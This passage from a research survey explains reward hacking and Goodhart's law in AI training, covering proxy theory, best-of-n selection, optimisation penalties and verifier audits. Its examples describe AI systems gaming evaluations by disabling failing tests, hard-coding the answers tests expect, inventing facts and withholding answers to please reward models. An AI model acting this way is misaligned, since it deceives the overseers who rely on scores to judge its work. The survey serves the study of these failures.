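Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's personal cost changes with effort, and their ratio is the amount of thinking effort that each extra unit of basic-skills effort displaces. Suppose a unit of basic-skills effort is worth 3. If it displaces half a unit of thinking effort, worth 2 per unit, the best bonus rate is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If it displaces a full unit worth 4, the rate is 3 − 4 = −1, and the school should not pay a bonus. If effort on one makes effort on the other easier, the ratio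 is negative and the best rate is above 3.

Older theories attributed weak incentives to workers' dislike of uncertain income. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, incentives generally fall short of the ideal even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Because the argument doesn't rely on a dislike of risk, it is easier to apply to AI, where worries about income play no part.

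Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which sold their products through either their own staff or independent representatives. The difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm would use its own staff. Prendergast (1999) reviewed work on incentives in firms and predicted more broadly that employers will tend not to use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort.

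A fixed wage works in this theory because people do some good work without a bonus. The AI counterpart would be a model that already tends to write maintainable code before anyone trains it to pass tests. It then matters how much of this tendency survives the training.

### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems. They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, that the evaluator covers fewer dimensions than exist, that the system's effort responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited. They also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these weights:

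$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The developer's true weight on quality $i$ is $w_i$, and the evaluator's weight is $r_i$. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than objectives the system has absorbed, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

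Their first proposition is that the system puts less effort into every unmeasured quality than the developer would want, which lowers the true value of the work. This happens because every quality keeps only the fraction $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, but measured qualities also gain a reward.

The proposition holds whether the loss is minor or serious. Suppose there are two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and all the weights $w$ and $r$ are 1. With 10 units of effort, the best split is 5 and 5, for a total value of 4.47. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system puts 8 units into the measured quality and 2 into the other, and the value falls by only 5%, to 4.24. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the unmeasured quality gets almost no effort and the loss approaches 29%.

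Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, $\tilde w_i / w_i$, to predict before deployment which qualities a system will overdo or neglect. For example, a reward model that overvalues pleasing the user relative to accuracy would produce flattery. But their claim that the system will put too little effort into a measured quality if the evaluator gives it less than its true weight is too strong. In the two-quality example, lowering $r$ to 0.9 still leaves the measured quality with 7.8 units, well above the ideal 5, because the unmeasured quality loses even more weight. When the total effort is fixed, a quality's index is informative only when compared with the indices of the other qualities.

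The second proposition concerns agents that use several tools, such as a search engine, a code editor and a database. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the agent passed a search result correctly to the editor. If every pair counts, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A team that checks five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities the team checks falls towards zero.

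That share counts every quality equally, although many pairs of tools may hardly matter. A single check on the finished result can also catch mistakes from many pairs. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured qualities may improve when they depend on the same effort as measured ones, for example when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

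### Proxies that never reverse the true order

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to maximise. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

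Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true reward, while one that gives them all the same value is useless as a guide.

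The theorem rules out the owner's proxy of counting only the attic and bedroom, which was safe when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Suppose the robot instead cleans each room with probability 0.5, which gives a proxy value of 1.0 and a true value of 1.5. If it raises the attic's probability to 0.6 and lowers the kitchen's to 0.3, the proxy rises to 1.1 but the true value falls to 1.4.

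The reason is that expected reward is linear. A policy's value is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy $\pi$ does so, with later steps usually counting for less. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a map, each reward increases fastest in one direction, which is the same everywhere on the map. When the true reward and the proxy have different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other. A set that includes every slight variation has room for that step. Only if the directions match, or one reward is flat, is there no such step.

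Rounding quality to pass or fail never ranks a worse patch above a better one, but it can rank a worse assistant above a better one once the results are averaged. Suppose the true quality of a patch runs from 0 to 10 and a patch passes if it reaches 5. An assistant that always writes patches of quality 6 has a pass rate of 100% and an average quality of 6. An assistant that writes a 10 half the time and a 4 the other half has a pass rate of 50% and an average quality of 7.

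*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a similar theorem for an agent whose reward is correct but whose predictions about its environment are wrong. Value is not linear in those predictions, so Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here. The new proof relies on value being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. Such a function can't be flat in one region and sloping in another, which again rules out rounding.

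Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room for slight variations. But if the list of policies is finite, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They find it by gradually changing the reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' coordinates must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but a particular test suite may not be one. For example, the attic-only proxy fails even when the robot is limited to its eight deterministic policies.

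Language models fall between these cases. They sample their words, so their policies are stochastic, but a model with a limited number of parameters may be unable to vary its behavior slightly in every possible way in every situation. For infinite sets of policies that don't allow all such variations, Skalse and colleagues found one example with an unhackable proxy and one without.

They also call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a reversal between two policies even if the difference in true value is tiny and training is unlikely to find them. It also counts policies that score low on the proxy but achieve an excellent true result, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which training is very unlikely to produce. So hackability means that a reversal is possible, not that it will happen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*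 (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and calls one hackable if maximising it leads to a worse true result than a reference policy does. For example, if the reference is a coding assistant before training, training it to maximise its pass rate would count as hacking only if maintainers then kept fewer of its patches.

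### The objection from utility theory

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s that seems to clear the single number of blame. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions, which apply to preferences between outcomes and between gambles on outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
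- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice, with the same probability, doesn't change the preference.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A single number, called utility, can represent preferences that meet these conditions. The better option always has the higher utility, and the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes. On this view, a score fails because of what goes into it, and using a single number does no harm.

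The objection is right that one number can be enough. The target $\sqrt{mu}$ is a single number, and an assistant rewarded with it would split its effort evenly. Wang and Huang's target is also a single number, a weighted sum of the qualities, and maximising it would by definition produce the best division of effort. They nevertheless argue that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator, and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But their first proposition depends on a quality that earns no reward, not on the score being a single number.

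However, von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences already known. To find the utility of a new patch, someone has to know how the maintainers would rank it, which is the laborious judgement the score was meant to replace. If a fault takes six months to appear, today's score can include at most an estimate of its probability, which is another proxy. An approximate utility also fails to meet Skalse and colleagues' standard, because over the set of all stochastic policies, any useful proxy that departs from the true ranking reverses the order of some pair of policies.

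Real preferences may also break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference at all, which some philosophers think is the case with virtues such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot represent goals that include such incomparable values.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's are consistent. Suppose one maintainer ranks three patches A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, so no single score per patch can match these preferences.

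Continuity fails for someone who puts security first and would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of a security hole, whatever the gain in speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such lexicographic preferences, which use a lower priority only to break ties on a higher one. However, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Miura that even a reward with several dimensions can't express some tasks.

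Tasks with many steps raise a further problem, because reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards along the way. Bowling and colleagues show that the four conditions always allow this if the reward for a step is the change in utility it causes, $u(\text{history} + \text{step}) - u(\text{history})$. This reward can depend on everything that happened earlier. For a coding assistant, a passing test run is worth a lot if the assistant fixed the bug, but nothing if it deleted the difficult tests ten steps earlier. They note that an observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, preferences must meet a fifth condition on how each step affects the value of what follows. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) likewise finds that simply adding up rewards requires an extra condition.

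Even a correct utility leaves out detail. A patch that is certain to be mediocre and a patch that may be excellent or disastrous can have the same utility, because the utility of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes. This doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose between them, but a maintainer deciding which part of a patch to repair, or whether to pay for a second review, needs the missing detail.

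## Why does optimising a score widen the gap?

Choosing the patch with the highest score also selects for errors that raised the score, so the gap can grow without any training or cheating. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people select or train for a higher score. The simplest way to increase it is to choose from more candidates.

Suppose a coding assistant writes several patches for one bug, and a judge model scores each of them. The score is

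$$S = V + X$$

where $V$ is the patch's true quality and $X$ is an independent error. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer keeps the patch with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. On average, the best of 10 patches scores about 2.18 and has a true quality of 1.09. The best of 100 scores about 3.55 and has a true quality of 1.77. The gap has grown from 1.09 to 1.77, but the developer still gets a better patch.

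Half of the winner's score comes from error because quality and error vary equally here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for normal variables, quality accounts for the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$ of the score's lead over the average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, that fraction would be a fifth, and the best of 10 would score 3.44 but have a true quality of 0.69.

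Someone who knows the two variances can correct the forecast by halving the winner's score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore describes this form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat. But halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the developer still gets the same patch. A perfect judge would have picked a patch of quality 1.54 from the same 10.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

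More selection can also make the chosen patch worse. Suppose a judge scores 99% of the assistant's patches correctly. The other 1% get the top score by disabling the failing test, but their true quality is −1.

| Patches to choose from | True quality of the winner, random errors | True quality of the winner, 1% disable the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
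| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.00 |

The judge grades 99 patches in 100 without error, but a batch of 10 has a 10% chance of including a patch that disables the test, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. True quality peaks at about 1.35 with around 16 patches. With 1,000, the developer is almost certain to get one that disables the test, and would do better picking at random.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the fall with a formula for the true quality of the winner:

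$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Here $u$ is a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that rank. As $N$ grows, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top ranks. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. Usual measures of a reward model's accuracy average over all ranks, so an error that affects only the top 1% barely changes them. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V(N)$ can decrease only if $Q(u)$ decreases somewhere, so selecting from more candidates never hurts if average quality rises with score at every rank.

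Random errors can also cause a downturn if very large ones are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If errors have a much heavier tail than quality, an outstanding score most likely comes from a very large error.

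Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this does to selection. They accept only work that scores above a threshold $t$ and then raise the threshold. With independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, the accepted work is no better than work picked at random, an outcome called catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality instead grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction between a weak and a strong law. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it finds that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

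Gui and colleagues study the case where quality has a maximum. If the score's errors are normally distributed, selecting for higher scores brings quality close to that maximum. If the errors have exponential tails, quality levels off, and if they are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to the average. Even with normally distributed errors, selecting by score can be worse than selecting at random if the errors vary most for bad work, because the highest scores then come mainly from bad work with lucky errors.

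It is less clear how heavy the errors' tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing above about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

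Tests on real answers have rarely found that choosing from more candidates makes the result worse. Gui and colleagues used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and several reward models. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, they gave one reward model the answers without the questions. The share of its choices that were correct peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When the model was also given the questions, the share peaked at 64 candidates, with no statistically supported fall after that.

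### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe. A coding assistant could show all four:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is an imperfect guide to the target, so the winning patch owes part of its score to luck, such as a flaky test that happened to pass.
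- *Extremal*: the relationship changes at the extremes. More error handling usually goes with a more careful patch, but the patch with the most of it hides every error from the user.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the target go together without one causing the other. Careful programmers write good fixes and long descriptions, but making the assistant write longer descriptions doesn't improve its fixes.
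- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy. The assistant works out which inputs the tests use and returns the expected answers for those inputs only.

Discounting high scores corrects the forecast only for the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Results from ordinary patches may give no warning of that change.

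### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

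They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity in the RLHF penalty. It averages, over the optimised model's outputs, the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become than it was under the original model. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for 10 candidates and 3.6 for 100. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

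$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ represents how quickly that gain erodes. The gold reward starts at zero, rises, and then falls after $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

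For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The whole gain disappears at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion candidates. Extreme optimisation takes so many candidates because best-of-n can only choose among outputs that the original model already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step and can move much further from the original.

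Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its prediction with 60,000. Larger proxies lost their gains more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the model being optimised was larger, it gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which the model moves away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial variant and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment didn't measure any gap between its scores and what people wanted.

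### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the highest gold reward, reached at the best number of candidates, depends on the amount of training data. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

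Their theory gives an approximate upper limit on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The bottleneck is optimisation when $K$ is small and data when $K$ is large. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.5 to 3.6.

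A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.2 model, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained each model against a proxy from either family, in four pairings. Two larger reward models together supplied the gold reward. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain on the proxy had no matching gain in gold reward, when both were measured in standard deviations. In one Qwen3 run, the unmatched share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600.

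The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. It ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, probably because a KL penalty limited how far the models could drift. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under the two tightest penalties.

That plateau hid large changes in behaviour. Models trained against the Qwen proxy, which rewarded confident detail, invented facts about nonexistent towns, laws and studies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, and models trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. One of them left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

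In this experiment, training strengthened the faults that the proxies rewarded, but it barely changed how often the models adopted a user's mistaken answer. The proxies gave about the same reward whether or not a response did this.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But it isn't mathematically inevitable for every imperfect proxy. With the independent normal errors in the first example, true reward never falls.

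### Weights, selection and prompts

People can optimise a system by changing its weights in training, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting its prompt. Wahi (2026) compares the three in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. He argues that the danger depends on where the proxy's errors lie as well as on how much the method can change the model, so training is not necessarily the most dangerous, even though it can change the model the most. His main illustration is an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies, and involves no language model.

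| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a. Wahi models training as a method that can shift probability freely among the outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. A prompt can shift probability in only one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Selection is ordinary best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples.

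Under proxy A, training raises the true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68 at eight samples, but with more samples it falls towards 0.10 as selection finds output e more often. The prompt ends at 0.60 because its limits stop it from concentrating on e. Under proxy B, training and selection lower the true reward from the start. The prompt's limits no longer help, because the fault lies in an output that was already common, and the prompt ends with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

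A system may therefore exploit its evaluator heavily even if it has changed little. In another of Wahi's examples, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.013 produces a larger gap than one of 0.280, because the smaller shift moves towards the error and the larger one moves away from it.

Changing a prompt can also inflate an evaluator's scores in production. Wahi reports a system in which a revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is a single case, and Wahi doesn't claim that it measures the relative danger of the three methods.

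### A correlation that breaks

People choose a proxy because it works on the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this. They require the proxy $\tilde R$ to correlate with the true reward $R$ on what the reference policy, which they call the *base policy*, does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

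Under the base policy, the proxy reward has mean $\tilde J$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$, and the true reward has mean $J$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This requirement excludes measures that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking means ending up with less true reward than the base policy, so an improvement that is smaller than hoped doesn't count as hacking.

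One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic the two are correlated. When the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the highway's on-ramps. This raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gave no information about the effect of doing so.

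The remedy is to penalise behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward and the fraction on the right is the gain on the proxy, both in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true gain is at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2.5 and $\chi^2$ to 16, the guaranteed minimum falls to (2.5 − 2.4)/0.8, or about 0.13.

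The penalty to subtract from the proxy is therefore $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true objective, and zero when the correlation is perfect.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence, the usual penalty in RLHF. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes about 7 to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average.

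Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation as well as how it acts there. In a simulator of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the individual choices but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The choice of divergence matters most with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. If a model made errors above 1,000 occur in one response in 100 instead of one in a billion, its average score would rise by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead made errors above 100,000 occur in one response in 10,000, the gain would be similar, but the KL divergence would be only 0.002. Chi-squared divergence would rise from about 100,000 in the first case to about 10 million in the second.

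Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence and doing no better than it on the target. Training may never produce these policies, and they cannot exist if the score has a maximum.

### What a limit on optimisation costs

A limit also prevents some real improvement. If errors are random, stopping at 10 patches instead of 100 lowers true quality by about 0.7. If 1% of patches disable the test, stopping at 10 raises true quality by about 1.0. A developer who can't tell which case applies should stop at 10 only if the second is more than about 40% likely.

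Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, so we can use their experiments to estimate how much true reward is lost. This table shows true rewards, where higher is better, and "best penalty" means the most successful of the six kinds of penalty they tried.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
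|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was disastrous in all three experiments. The best penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement for traffic and 86% for glucose, but only 21% for the pandemic. The usual KL penalty achieved almost no improvement for the pandemic and did slightly worse than the base policy for glucose. In a fourth experiment, with a language model, the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the KL penalty.

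Gao and colleagues found even less benefit from a KL penalty. In their setup the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

A KL limit also guarantees little unless it is very tight. When the proxy's errors lie within a range of width $w$, Wahi shows that the average error can grow by at most $w\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the best of 10 candidates, this bound is already 84% of $w$.

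Other methods target doubtful scores instead of limiting all movement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each response and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the score. This could also penalise an unusual but excellent patch, because the reward model may be unsure about it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains for the worst case among all the possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. If the assumed correlation is right, this guards against poor results under any of them, but it may lower performance on the one that actually applies.

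More data allows a looser limit. On theoretical grounds, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n also grows with $\log n$, a developer with ten times as many comparisons could consider up to about ten times as many candidates.

Finding the right limit for a particular proxy requires some measurements of the target. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer normally can't observe true reward. Gui and colleagues used half of a set of responses with known correctness to choose a cap on the number of candidates, then checked the cap on the other half. They warn against extrapolating beyond the number of candidates tested. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, true quality had already started to fall when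 the errors had the heaviest tails. It was still rising when the tails were slightly heavy, although the theory predicts that it must eventually fall.

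## How is the gap measured, and how large is it in AI evaluations today?

Developers need a *reference standard* to set a limit on optimisation, or just to measure the gap. This is a judgement they can check the score against, one that is more trusted but takes more effort to obtain. METR used maintainers' reviews. Other tasks may use a panel of experts, a larger model or, in rare cases, a program that computes the right answer exactly.

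### Auditing a verifier before training

A developer can audit a verifier before any model trains against it by using it to score work of known, varied quality and comparing the scores with the reference standard. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for their access-rule task, where a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The program scores an explanation by combining the share of its cited features that matter with the share of a sufficient set that it cites. For 60 situations, they prepared explanations that ranged from faithful to padded with irrelevant features or ending in the wrong decision.

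They calculated three numbers for each verifier. With $\tilde r$ as the verifier's score and $r^*$ as the reference score, the first two are

$$\text{reward gap} = \mathbb{E}\,|\tilde r - r^*| \qquad\qquad \text{signed gap} = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r - r^*]$$

A verifier is optimistic if its signed gap is positive, meaning it scores work above its true worth, and pessimistic if the gap is negative. (The signed gap is subtracted in the opposite order from the proxy gap $\Delta$, so a false positive counts as +1 here.) The third number is the selection error, which is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs.

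Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the same small model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's explanations had a true score of 0.731 at the start. Where the last column shows two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier | Reward gap | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision word | 0.629 | 0.504 | 0.714 |
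| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only for missing features | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.271 | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

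The verifier that checks only the decision word does no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision and get the same score. The sufficiency verifier picks the worse explanation about one time in five because it can't detect padding. By the end of one run against this verifier, the model cited 8.6 features on average, up from 5.1, and one late explanation cited eight features when three were enough.

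The check for missing features and the 15% misreading have almost the same selection error and did similar damage, but a developer watching the training score would probably be pleased with the first run and abandon the second. With the check for missing features, the training score ended at 0.974, when the true score was 0.692. The 15% misreading is pessimistic, and its training score fell below the true one.

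A large gap can also be harmless. Some verifiers used an outdated policy with one rule missing, and by the end of training they scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 too low. They still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the trained models reached 0.875 and 0.840, as good as in runs that used the exact program. A judge model instead scored the untrained model's explanations too high, at 0.884 rather than 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected training to exploit it. But the audit found a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly negative signed gap, and the trained model finished at 0.865.

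They summarise the pattern in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

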